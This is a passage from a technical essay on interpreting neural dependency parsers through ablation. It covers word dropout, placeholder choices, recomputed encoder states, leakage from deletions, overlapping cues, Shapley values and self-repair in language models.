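where count(w) is the number of times w occurs in the training data and α is 0.25. For a word that occurs 100 times, the probability is only about 0.25%. Kasai and Frank (2019), in *Jabberwocky Parsing*, calculate that this setting replaces about 0.9% of the words in the Penn Treebank. The parser would hardly ever have met an unknown preposition where *from* stands.

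Word dropout also leaves the part-of-speech tag in place. If we replace *Paris* with the unknown-word vector, the encoder still receives the tag showing that a proper noun follows *from*. Removing the tag as well would require a vector for an unknown tag, which the parser doesn't learn to handle in ordinary training.

Kasai and Frank's experiments show how much this matters. They tested a graph-based parser with a BiLSTM on sentences in which they kept the tags but took away the words. In one condition, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem *Jabberwocky*, they replaced every word with the unknown-word vector, which in their parser consists of zeros. In the other, they replaced each word with a random one from the 50 most frequent words with the same tag. Neither changes the length of a sentence or any distance in it. These are the LAS results on English development data, with correct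 tags:

| Training | Original words | All words unknown | Random words with the same tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word dropout | 92.3 | 39.1 | 56.3 |
| Word dropout with α = 0.25 | 92.4 | 43.4 | 56.4 |
| 20% of all words dropped | 92.6 | 82.7 | 69.1 |
| 80% of all words dropped | 91.4 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| Tags only, no words | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 |

The parser trained without word dropout lost 53 points when all words were unknown, even though the distances between words hadn't changed. A parser trained on tags alone scored only about seven points below the same starting point. So about 46 of the 53 points come from how an ordinary parser responds to unfamiliar input, rather than from losing information that every parser needs. The usual word dropout setting, α = 0.25, recovered only about four points. Dropping 20% of all words in training recovered almost 44, without reducing accuracy on normal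 sentences.

Replacing a single word is much less drastic than replacing all nouns, main verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers. Even when Kasai and Frank did the latter, keeping the function words, the parser without word dropout reached 82.1 LAS with unknown words and 81.3 with random ones. But the pattern suggests that experimenters who use the unknown-word vector should train the parser with more word dropout than Falenska and Kuhn did.

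Random words can also produce sequences like "it stays the shuttle", in which a verb has an object it can't take. When Kasai and Frank kept the function words and tested a parser trained with 20% word dropout, F1 for direct objects was 86.7 with unknown words and 80.3 with random ones. For indirect objects, it was 62.5 and 28.6. A random word with the right tag can therefore cause more parsing errors than an unknown word, at least if the parser was trained with unknown words.

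The score of 85.4 for tags alone also limits what we can learn from an unknown-word placeholder. If accuracy hardly changes when we replace *Paris* in this way, the parser doesn't need to know which noun follows *from*, but it may still depend on there being a noun. Kasai and Frank used detailed English tags, which distinguish several forms of verbs and nouns. Falenska and Kuhn used a coarser set shared by all languages, so their tags probably preserve somewhat less information.

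### Learning the least harmful placeholder

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a principled way to choose a replacement. It distinguishes two kinds of harm, both of which occur when *Monday* replaces *Paris*. Deletion, in the paper's sense, is the loss of information that the original value contained. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may make the input resemble a different one or conflict with the rest of it.

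To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the value with the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions:

a* = the a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the original model's prediction for input X, M(X, a) is its prediction with a in place of the value under study, and L measures how much the two differ. Training changes only a, not the model's weights. Li and Janson initialize a to the average value and improve it by gradient descent.

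A replacement chosen without looking at the input can't have a lower average loss than a*. Let g(a) be the average loss with the constant a. If we instead draw a random replacement A without looking at the input, the average loss is the average of g(A), which can't be lower than g(a*), the smallest possible value of g. This argument covers zero vectors, averages and randomly drawn values.

In practice, the difference can be large. Li and Janson tested parts of GPT-2-small, a transformer language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with *John*. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros, 33.0% of that with the average, and 17.7% of that with values from other random inputs. By their reasoning, almost nine tenths of the component's apparent importance under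 zero replacement was spoofing.

They also applied the idea to words, which is closer to the parser experiment. They asked a larger model, GPT-2-XL, to complete facts such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% with the original subject, 12.3% when they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and 8.7% when they replaced those vectors with a learned constant. Noise is a poor placeholder because adding it leaves some of the original vector's information in place.

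An experimenter could keep all the parser's weights fixed and learn one vector for s1R that changes the intact parser's action scores as little as possible. The vector would probably resemble a typical rightmost child of s1. The remaining drop would measure what *Paris* contributes beyond the fact that *letter* has an ordinary right child. Li and Janson's proof doesn't guarantee a smaller drop than with deletion, because deletion shortens the sequence instead of putting another value in the same place. The proof also covers only the loss that the vector is trained to minimise, not LAS.

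Later work is divided on whether a constant is the right choice. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, includes optimal ablation as a baseline. But it bases its evaluations on values taken from a related input, citing the argument that a network should receive only values it would produce itself. A learned vector does little damage on average but needn't correspond to any real word. Substituting a real word avoids that problem but may do more damage.

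The effect of the placeholder also depends on how much of the model an experimenter replaces. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), replacing the parts that a prediction needed gave results within seven points of each other, whether the replacements were zero, average or resampled values. When everything else was replaced, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros but only 3% with resampled values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that scores for one-at-a-time ablation ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with averages, while its own method of ranking components was stable across four kinds of replacement. Since one token is a small part of a sentence, the choice of placeholder may not matter much in a parser, but an experimenter should try at least two.

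### A comparison that would isolate distance

Falenska and Kuhn tested only deletion. Adding two more conditions would show how much of the drop comes from distance:

| Condition | Encoder's input | Distance from *letter* to *arrived* | What follows *from* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | *The letter from arrived late* | 2 | *arrived* |
| Deletion with original positions | *The* (1) *letter* (2) *from* (3) *arrived* (5) *late* (6) | 2 in the sequence, 3 by the supplied numbers | *arrived* |
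| Placeholder | *The letter from* ___ *arrived late* | 3 | The placeholder |

An experimenter could give the parser each token's original position by adding a position vector to the token's input vector, as transformers commonly do. This is unusual for recurrent networks, but *Positional Encoding Helps Recurrent Neural Networks Handle a Large Vocabulary* (2024) cites an earlier study in which an LSTM with position vectors summarised texts better than one without. The intact parser used for comparison would need the same position vectors, because otherwise any general benefit from them would make the drop look smaller.

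Suppose, hypothetically, that deleting a word lowers LAS by 3.0 points, deleting it but keeping the other words' original positions lowers it by 2.0, and replacing it with a placeholder lowers it by 1.7. About one point of the original drop would then come from changed distances. Another 0.3 might come from the odd sequence *from arrived*, and the remaining 1.7 from losing the word itself. These shares would be approximate, because the encoder might still rely partly on its own count of the tokens, and the placeholder might do some harm or reveal something about the tree.

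To help check the result, the experimenter could run the reverse test and insert a placeholder between *Paris* and *arrived* without deleting anything. The encoder would still receive every word, so any drop would have to come from the longer distance or from the placeholder itself.

Even this comparison can't fully separate distance from structure. The original positions show that a word is missing between *letter* and *arrived*, and by the formula for s1 and s0, any word there must descend from one of the two. If restoring the positions eliminated most of the drop, the parser might have relied on the distance itself or on evidence that *letter* already had something attached to it. In either case, it would have relied little on the fact that the missing word was *Paris*.

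## Do repeated recomputation and the choice of token affect the result?

An ordinary parser computes one state per word and uses it throughout the sentence. Falenska and Kuhn's ablated parsers may use several states for the same word, depending on which token is missing at each decision. This variation might make them harder to train, regardless of what the missing token contributed. The drops in accuracy also depend on how the procedure picks the token to remove.

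### One word, several states

In *The letter from Paris arrived late*, *letter* is s0, s1 or b0 at seven of the twelve decisions. An ordinary parser gives the scorer the same vector for *letter* all seven times. In a test of s0L, the scorer receives three different ones:

| Decision | Correct action | Role of *letter* | Missing from the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Shift *letter* | b0 | Nothing |
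| 3 | Attach *The* to *letter* | s0 | Nothing |
| 4 | Shift *from* | s0 | *The* |
| 5 | Shift *Paris* | s1 | Nothing |
| 7 | Attach *Paris* to *letter* | s1 | *from* |
| 8 | Shift *arrived* | s0 | *The* |
| 9 | Attach *letter* to *arrived* | s1 | Nothing |

The encoder now has to process the complete sentence and each shortened version with the same weights. If this is difficult, LAS could fall even when the parser needs none of the removed words.

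In the transition-based parser, it shouldn't matter much that the states differ from one decision to the next. Kiperwasser and Goldberg compute a loss at each decision and add these up over the sentence:

loss(sentence) = Σ_t loss(configuration_t, states_t)

Each term in the loss depends only on the states at that decision, and the scorer never compares the vector for *letter* at decision 4 with the one at decision 5. If training follows the correct actions, the chance that a given word is missing at a given decision is the same whether one random token is removed for the whole sentence or a new one is drawn at each decision. The average loss for any given weights is therefore also the same. With a new token each time, the encoder still has to handle a greater variety of inputs, and training perhaps becomes noisier.

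This argument doesn't apply to the graph-based parser. Its loss compares the total score of the correct tree with that of the best wrong tree, so arcs scored on different versions of the sentence compete directly. In a test of siblings, the parser might have to choose between *arrived* and *Paris* as the head of *late* by comparing a score computed without *letter* with one computed without *from*.

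Other parsers work well with encoder states that change during parsing. Mohammadshahi and Henderson (2019), in *Graph-to-Graph Transformer for Transition-based Dependency Parsing*, built one transformer parser that encodes the sentence once and another that re-encodes the stack and buffer at every decision. Both matched or beat earlier transition-based parsers. Adding the partly built tree to the encoder's input improved accuracy substantially and meant that even the first parser's states changed as the tree grew. But these changes added useful information, whereas deleting a token only removes information, and an LSTM may not handle changing states as well as a transformer.

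The truncated constituency parsers that Gaddy and colleagues trained give some evidence about LSTMs. The parsers ran a separate LSTM around each phrase boundary, and those with three-word windows lost only 2.3 points of F1. That drop includes the effect of removing all the more distant words, so the separate runs can't have done great harm. However, each boundary still had a single state, which the parser used for every phrase that began or ended there.

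### The s2R control

Falenska and Kuhn address the problem in a footnote. Removing s2R caused almost no harm, which they take as a sign that recomputing the states has no "strong negative effect on training". This is a sensible check, but it only works if removing s2R changes the states often enough.

When s2 has no right child, the ablated parser uses the ordinary states, as it does at all twelve decisions in *The letter from Paris arrived late*. s2R contains a token only when a word with a right child has two other words above it on the stack. This happens in *She gave Mary a small book*, after the parser has attached *Mary* to *gave* and shifted *a* and *small*. *Mary* is s2R when the parser shifts *book*, and again when it attaches *a* to *book*.

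Neither decision seems to require *Mary*, so s2R is a good control in the sense that the parser loses little useful information without it. But s2R may rarely be there to remove, and it would be empty even more often in a language like Korean, where heads mostly follow their dependents.

Falenska and Kuhn chart how often each position contains a token, but they print no counts and don't mention the frequency of s2R when they use it as a control. The chart's axis runs to 400,000 configurations, so the bar for a position with 20,000 cases would be only one twentieth of the full height.

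A rough calculation shows why the frequency matters. By the earlier estimate, an average drop of about 0.35 points in the transition-based parser could go unnoticed because of variation between training runs. For several invented frequencies, the table shows how much damage recomputation could do in the s2R test without being noticed. The last column applies the same damage per decision to a position that contains a token 40% of the time, about the frequency of s0L in the *letter* example.

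| Decisions at which s2R contains a token | Largest hidden loss at those decisions | Resulting drop for a position at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 5% | 7.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 1.75 points | 0.7 points |
| 40% | 0.9 points | 0.35 points |

If s2R contains a token at 20% of decisions or more, the footnote is fairly convincing. At 5% or less, there could still be a sizeable effect. The calculation assumes that the damage per decision doesn't depend on how often tokens are missing, which may be wrong in either direction. An encoder that rarely receives shortened sentences is trained little on them, but it also doesn't have to lose much accuracy on complete ones.

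### Better controls in the same results

Falenska and Kuhn's other results are more informative here than the s2R result. Each drop includes any damage from recomputation in that test, so the damage can't be larger than the drop unless losing the word helped the parser. The best controls are therefore positions that often contain a token, but where removing it causes only a small drop.

One of these is b1, the second word in the buffer. It is present at far more decisions than s0L or s1R, yet removing s0L and s1R caused larger drops. If recomputation were the main cause, removing b1 should have caused the larger drop. Some of the difference could still be due to distance, because b1 is beyond b0 and its removal doesn't bring s1, s0 and b0 closer together.

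The third word in the buffer, b2, may be an even better control. It is present whenever at least three words are unread, and it had the second-lowest impact of the 15 positions on the chart. Falenska and Kuhn also trained a parser without b2 but don't discuss the result.

For the graph-based parser, Falenska and Kuhn also removed words that were close to the head or dependent in the sentence but weren't siblings, children or grandparents. Such words right next to the head or dependent are more common than children of the dependent, but removing the children did more harm, which recomputation alone can't explain either. They counted these frequencies only for the arcs the parser chose, not for all the pairs it scored, but the order is probably the same for all pairs, since nearly every word has a neighbour and many have no children.

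I would therefore expect recomputation to account for only a minor part of the largest drops.

### A matched control

So recomputation can't fully explain the largest drops, but these comparisons don't show how much of them it explains. A matched control would show this. Whenever the test of s1R removes a token, the control would remove an unrelated token at the same distance from the scored words, preferably with the same part of speech. Both parsers would then have the same number of shortened sentences, at the same decisions. Khandelwal and colleagues used random deletions for a similar purpose in language models, but they matched only the number of words.

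Matching the distance is harder than it sounds. Unless the parser has used SWAP, every word between s1 and s0 descends from one of them, so there is no unrelated word to remove there. An experimenter would need two controls:

- A token outside the stretch from s1 to b0. Removing it changes the encoder states but not the distances among the scored words.
- A more remote descendant between s1 and s0. When *Paris* is s1R, this could be *from*, which depends on *Paris*. Removing it brings *letter* and *arrived* one position closer together, just as removing *Paris* does.

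Suppose removing s1R lowers LAS by 2.5 points, removing the remote descendant by 1.1, and removing the outside token by 0.4. Recomputation would explain at most about 0.4 points and the shorter distance roughly another 0.7, leaving 1.4 for the rightmost child. That figure would probably underestimate the child's contribution, because the control tokens also contain some useful information.

Detecting differences this small requires several training runs. With six runs per treebank, the standard error of a difference between two averages would fall from about 0.17 to 0.07 points. An experimenter could start from the parser code that Faleńska released.

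### Picking one of several tokens

Falenska and Kuhn remove only one randomly chosen token from a position. The encoder might lose *long* from *The long handwritten letter* but keep *handwritten*, which still shows that the noun has an adjective. The drop therefore measures the value of one more word in that position, not of everything in it.

Removing only one token per position affects comparisons between positions, because a word has at most one grandparent but can have many siblings. Removing the grandparent leaves none, while removing one sibling may leave several others. The drop for siblings was already the largest in the graph-based parser, and removing all of them might have made it larger.

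The random choice also adds noise, but probably not much. Suppose a development set has 10,000 tokens, and for 5% of them the choice determines whether the parser is right or wrong, with even odds. If these cases are independent, the standard deviation of LAS is about 0.1 points, less than the variation between training runs. Averaging the same parser's scores over several sets of random choices would reduce this noise further.

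### Mistakes that change later removals

A mistake by the transition-based parser can change which tokens are missing later. For example, if the parser has failed to attach *Paris* to *letter*, there is nothing to remove when testing s1R.

In a test of s0L, a mistake can have the opposite effect. Suppose the parser shifts *arrived* too early and then attaches *Paris* to it. *Paris* is now the leftmost child of *arrived*, so the test removes it when the parser decides whether to attach *letter*, although s0L should have been empty.

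Such mistakes can make a drop larger or smaller, and are more common in some languages than others. The intact transition-based parser gets the head or label wrong for more than a third of tokens in Korean, but for fewer than a tenth in the Penn Treebank. In Korean, the removed word is therefore less likely to be the one that belongs in the position.

The ablated parser also trains only on configurations from the correct tree, so its training doesn't include removals caused by its own mistakes. Kiperwasser and Goldberg's original parser avoided this limitation by following its highest-scoring action during training, even when that action was wrong. When a wrong action scored only slightly below the correct one, the parser took it 10% of the time. A dynamic oracle determined the best actions available after each mistake. Training the ablated parsers this way would prepare them for unusual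 removals.

It would not make the removals the same for every parser, which would require testing single decisions in correct configurations, as suggested earlier.

### Can the deletions reveal the correct tree?

The graph-based parser avoids this problem because its siblings, children and grandparents come from the correct tree in both training and evaluation. But a retrained parser could then learn something about the answer from which tokens are deleted. Falenska and Kuhn don't discuss this possibility, so what follows is an inference from their procedure. How the answer would leak depends on which tokens they removed for wrong pairs.

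The removed token may have been another child of the candidate head. In *The letter from Paris arrived late*, the only child of *Paris* is *from*. When the parser scores *Paris* as the head of *from*, there is no other child, so nothing is removed. When it scores *Paris* as the head of any other word, *from* is removed. The state of *Paris* would contain traces of *from* only in the correct pair, which would be a clue to the correct head. The clue is much weaker across the whole sentence, where four of the six correct pairs lose a token, compared with 15 of the 30 wrong ones.

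Alternatively, the choice of which token to remove may depend only on the dependent. In *They sent a letter from Paris*, the phrase *from Paris* could describe the letter or the sending. If the correct head of *Paris* is *letter*, its grandparent is *sent*, so a test that removes grandparents will remove *sent* whenever the parser scores a possible head for *Paris*. *Sent* then has no ordinary encoder state, which could help the parser rule it out, even though it is the most plausible wrong head. If the correct head is *sent*, the grandparent is the artificial root, so no word is removed. The parser could therefore learn to choose the verb whenever it is present.

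Either leak would only shrink the drops, so it wouldn't undermine Falenska and Kuhn's conclusion that structural context matters. But it could change the ranking of siblings, children and grandparents, because some deletions may leak more information than others.

Researchers have documented a leak of this kind in remove-and-retrain tests on images. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If the experimenter removes the object's pixels, a retrained network can learn which side has the gap and so remain accurate without the most important pixels.

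Rong and colleagues describe the leak using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much A reveals about B. Let C be the correct class, M the pattern of removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the experimenter wants to measure, and the second is the information in the pattern. The third corrects for any of the pattern's information that the altered image doesn't reveal, and is zero if the network can work out the whole pattern from the image. In the left-right example, with both sides equally likely, this gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even though no pixels of the object remain.

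The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the patterns of supposedly important pixels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With one method of choosing the pixels, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images. When they filled in removed pixels with a fixed colour, another network could identify those pixels almost perfectly.

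To hide the pattern, they replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This also made their two rankings of eight methods for finding important pixels more consistent. One ranking came from removing the most important pixels first, the other from removing the least important first. With the fixed colour, the two rankings were unrelated after retraining (a correlation of −0.01), but with the new filling the correlation was 0.61. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses this procedure as a check against leakage.

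In the parser, C corresponds to whether a candidate head is correct, and M to which token is missing. Deleting a word hides the pattern better than a fixed colour does, because nothing marks the gap. *She gave a small book* looks complete without *Mary*, but *The letter from arrived late* clearly lacks something. However, the image patterns came from a trained network's explanations, while the parser's deletions come directly from the correct answers.

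Rong and colleagues' experiment with patterns alone would be easy to adapt. An experimenter could train a scorer that receives only the position of the missing token relative to each candidate head and dependent. If it found correct heads much more often than a scorer that receives only the distance between the head and dependent, the deletions would be leaking information.

Taking the relations from predicted trees would limit the leak, because the deletions could then reveal only what another parser had predicted from the sentence. Some leakage would remain, since that parser's input would have included the missing word. The predictions for the training sentences would have to come from parsers that hadn't trained on them, because a parser's trees for its own training data are often nearly perfect. Falenska and Kuhn did something similar for part-of-speech tags, splitting the training data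 into five parts and tagging each one with a model trained on the other four.

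## Can overlap between words hide or exaggerate a word's influence?

Each of Falenska and Kuhn's ablated parsers loses at most one word per decision. Words often repeat or complete each other's information, so removing them one at a time can miss a loss entirely or count the same loss twice.

### Two cues for one decision

Suppose a parser has two cues, A and B, for a certain kind of decision. The table shows its accuracy on those decisions in two imaginary cases:

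| Cues available | If either cue is enough | If the parser needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 | 90 |
| B only | 90 | 70 |
| A only | 90 | 70 |
| Neither | 70 | 70 |

Suppose removing two cues, A and B, together lowers the parser's score by 20 points. If either cue is enough, removing just one doesn't change the score because the other is still there. If the parser needs both, removing either one lowers the score by 20 points because one cue is useless without the other. The two single drops then add up to 40 points, twice what the parser loses when both cues are removed.

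*Conditional Co-Ablation* defines the interaction between two parts of a network as the effect of removing both minus the two separate effects. Applied to accuracy, this is

interaction = drop without A and B − drop without A − drop without B

The interaction between two cues is the drop from removing both minus the drops from removing each one alone. If removing both causes a drop of 20, the interaction is 20 − 0 − 0 = +20 when either cue is enough, and 20 − 20 − 20 = −20 when the parser needs both. Falenska and Kuhn did not measure the joint drop, so the interaction can't be calculated from their results.

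Grammar supplies examples of both. In *We sold the mother of these lambs that was ill*, the clause *that was ill* could describe the mother or the lambs. Since *was* is singular, it must describe the mother, provided the parser can tell that *lambs* is plural. The determiner *these* and the ending of *lambs* both mark the plural. The noun *sheep* is the same in the singular and the plural, so we can vary the two cues separately:

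| Phrase | What marks the plural |
|---|---|
| *these lambs* | Determiner and noun |
| *the lambs* | Noun only |
| *these sheep* | Determiner only |
| *the sheep* | Neither |

The sentence is ambiguous only with *the sheep*, where a parser might attach the clause to the nearer noun. So changing *these* to *the* should do no harm before *lambs* but could cause a mistake before *sheep*. (Deleting *these* would be a less clean test, because a bare *sheep* already suggests a plural.) A treebank contains many phrases of both kinds, so the drop for a position such as s1L averages over words that are redundant in some sentences and essential in others.

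The same sentence also contains cues that only work together. In the version with *the lambs*, the parser needs both the plural number of *lambs* and the singular number of *was*. Hiding either one removes the clue, so hiding the other as well does no further harm.

### What a Shapley value averages

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. To apply them here, imagine giving the parser its cues one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much accuracy rises when A arrives. The Shapley value of A is the average of these rises. With two cues, there are only two orders:

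Shapley(A) = ½ × [accuracy(A) − accuracy(neither)] + ½ × [accuracy(A and B) − accuracy(B)]

If either cue is enough, A's value is ½ × (90 − 70) + ½ × (90 − 90) = 10. If the parser needs both, A's value is ½ × (70 − 70) + ½ × (90 − 70) = 10. B has the same value as A, so the two values add up to 20 in each case, which is the joint loss. The values always add up to the joint loss because the rises in any one order add up to the total gain.

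Removing A alone measures only the second bracketed term, A's value when B is present. The Shapley value also includes A's value without B, so it counts the loss exactly once.

However, A has a Shapley value of 10 in both cases, so we still need the interaction to tell whether the cues can replace each other or depend on each other. Shapley values are also calculated partly from tests with several words missing, which makes the problem of off-distribution input worse.

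### Adding a substitute for half of the encoder

Another way to study overlap is to remove one source of information and add a possible substitute. The subtree vectors that de Lhoneux and colleagues gave to parsers with only one direction of the BiLSTM were such a substitute. They come from a method called composition, which Chris Dyer and colleagues had introduced in *Transition-Based Dependency Parsing with Stack Long Short-Term Memory* (2015). For a dependent d attached to a head h with relation r, the new vector is

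c = tanh(U[h; d; r] + e)

where U and e are learned. For *a small cat*, the parser first combines *cat* with *small*, then combines the result with *a*. In Dyer's parser, which had no BiLSTM, composition raised LAS from 89.6 to 90.9 on English and from 83.6 to 85.7 on Chinese, according to de Lhoneux and colleagues.

In their own parser, they got better results by computing the vector with an LSTM cell instead of the formula above. These are the LAS scores for that version on development data:

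| Language | Full BiLSTM | No forward LSTM | No forward LSTM, with composition | No backward LSTM | No backward LSTM, with composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Greek | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| Basque | 73.3 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 67.4 |
| Chinese | 72.9 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| Czech | 87.9 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| English | 82.0 | 80.3 | 81.9 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
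| Finnish | 79.3 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| French | 87.5 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Hebrew | 80.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
| Japanese | 94.6 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| Average | 81.4 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 75.1 | 75.7 |

Removing the backward LSTM lowered the parser's score by 6.3 points on average, and composition recovered only 0.6 of them (9.5%). Removing the forward LSTM lowered it by just 1.6 points, and composition recovered 1.4 of them (87.5%). Composition recovered all of the forward LSTM loss in French and Hebrew, but less than a third of it in Basque.

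De Lhoneux and colleagues attribute the difference to the words each LSTM covers. The forward LSTM summarises the words to the left, most of which the parser has already built into subtrees. The backward LSTM summarises the words to the right, many of which the parser has not reached yet, so they are not yet in any subtree.

Adding composition to the full BiLSTM raised the average only from 81.4 to 81.6. The gain could be this small because subtree vectors are useless to this kind of parser, or because they overlap with what the LSTMs already provide. We can test for overlap with the forward LSTM because we have scores for all four combinations of it and composition, as in the table of imaginary cues. From 81.6, removing composition lowers the average by 0.2 points and removing the forward LSTM lowers it by 0.4, but removing both lowers it by 1.8. The interaction is therefore +1.2, so most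 of what the two sources provide is the same. For the backward LSTM and composition, the separate drops are 5.9 and 0.2 and the joint drop is 6.5. The interaction is only +0.4, so these two sources overlap much less.

A small drop in performance after removing the forward LSTM could mean that the parser hardly needs the words to the left, or that it can get the same information elsewhere. A single removal can't distinguish these explanations, but adding a substitute can help. If the substitute helps very little when the forward LSTM is present and a lot when it is missing, the second explanation is much more likely.

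A substitute that doesn't help is weaker evidence, because it may contain the right information in a form the parser can't use well. Subtree vectors also depend on the parser's earlier decisions, so a wrong attachment produces a misleading vector. De Lhoneux and colleagues suggest that these errors may offset some of the benefit of composition in the full parser.

Their results show another overlap, within the input vectors. These contained a part-of-speech tag and a vector computed from the word's letters, both of which help to identify a word's grammatical role. With the full BiLSTM, leaving out the tags lowered the parser's score by 0.3 points on average and leaving out the letter-based vectors lowered it by 2.2, but leaving out both lowered it by 5.5. In Finnish, where word endings carry much of the grammar, the drops were 1.1, 6.8 and 16.5 points. Someone who left out only the tags would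 seriously underestimate their influence.

Falenska and Kuhn found that an explicit vector for s0L adds nothing when the encoder is intact. An experimenter could adapt the substitute test to single words by removing s0L from the encoder and giving its input vector directly to the scorer. If this restored most of the lost accuracy, the drop would have come mainly from losing the word itself, not from changed distances or repeated recomputation.

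### Self-repair in models that are not retrained

Falenska and Kuhn's parsers can learn during retraining to compensate for a missing word. A trained network can sometimes compensate without retraining, because its later components respond to what the earlier ones produce. Researchers call this self-repair and have studied it mainly in transformer language models, by removing internal components instead of words.

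In these models, each layer adds its output to a running vector, and the final vector determines a score for every possible next word. A component's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to a word's score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure

self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the component's direct effect

If a component adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

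*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output for a different statement. In some cases a later attention layer then contributed more. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less. For layers replaced in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a component is unimportant because removing it has little effect.

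Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, from several families of models. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Some self-repair happened simply because these models rescale the running vector before computing the scores. Removing a head tends to shrink that vector, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

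We don't know how much of the rest involves a backup taking over. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a score, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though nothing has replaced the missing component.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and weakened the signal from the most important components in steps instead of deleting it. The contributions of most later components changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing at first and then change abruptly. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 reliably opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers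 Immediately Correct Each Other*, also found opposition during normal use, with neighbouring layers partly cancelling each other's output in five of seven model families.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* instead describes backups that stay inactive until something else fails. Its main example is the set of heads that GPT-2-small uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing the three main heads reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

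This positive interaction fits dormant backups, but it doesn't rule out opposition, and both mechanisms may well exist. In the example with 1.0 and 0.7, removing the early component lowers the score by 0.3, removing the later one raises it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The interaction is 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = +0.7. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2-small behave like the later component here, but the rest of their evidence comes from a single true-or-false task.

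If a later component always opposes the removed one, a small drop in performance correctly measures the removed component's net contribution. But if a backup component that was inactive in the intact model takes over after the removal, the drop understates what the removed component was doing.

Deleting a word from a trained parser is a different kind of test, because it changes only the input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then tested them on damaged ones. The models still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the earlier numbers were blank or wrong. Switching off attention heads in any one layer made little difference on average, so the recovery didn't depend on one specialised group of heads. The remaining numbers still follow the rule, much as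 *lambs* still marks the plural when *these* is deleted.

None of these studies tested a BiLSTM parser. A parser with only two recurrent layers has fewer later components that could compensate for a removed word. Overlap between words is therefore probably the more important reason for small drops in an evaluation-time ablation.

### Reading single drops and testing pairs

Because of overlap, a small drop in accuracy like the one for s2R doesn't show that a word is irrelevant. A large drop is harder to attribute to redundancy, which makes single drops smaller. But we can't add the drops for s0L and s1R or treat them as separate shares of accuracy. If the parser sometimes needs both words for the same decision, both drops include the same mistakes.

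Removing pairs of words would resolve some of this uncertainty, but at a high cost if every test requires retraining. Falenska and Kuhn's gradient charts show 15 positions for the transition-based parser and 10 for the graph-based one. Testing all of them on ten treebanks, with six training runs each, would require this many parsers:

| Positions removed | Transition-based | Graph-based |
|---|---|---|
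| Each position alone | 900 | 600 |
| Every pair of positions | 6,300 | 2,700 |
| One chosen position together with each of the others | 840 | 540 |

The last row follows the approach of *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which removes a known set of components and then tests the others again. For instance, an experimenter could remove s0L throughout and look for positions whose removal now does more harm than before.

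Interactions are also noisier than single drops, because each one combines four average scores instead of two. With one run per treebank, the standard error of an interaction for the transition-based parser would be about 2 × 0.12 = 0.24 points, so an interaction smaller than about half a point could easily be noise. Six runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.1.

Removing words only at evaluation time would avoid most of the training, but sentences with two words missing are even less like the training data, and this mismatch might cause some of the apparent interaction.

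Even testing every pair would miss some overlaps. In *these three lambs*, the determiner, the numeral and the noun all mark the plural, so the parser could lose any two of them and still have that information. Testing every combination of 15 positions would take 32,768 conditions per treebank, including the intact parser. It would be more practical to start with combinations chosen on grammatical grounds, such as s0L and another left child of s0. In *I know that she left*, these are *that* and *she*, each of which can indicate the clause's label.

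## Does the test work on pretrained transformers and newer recurrent models?

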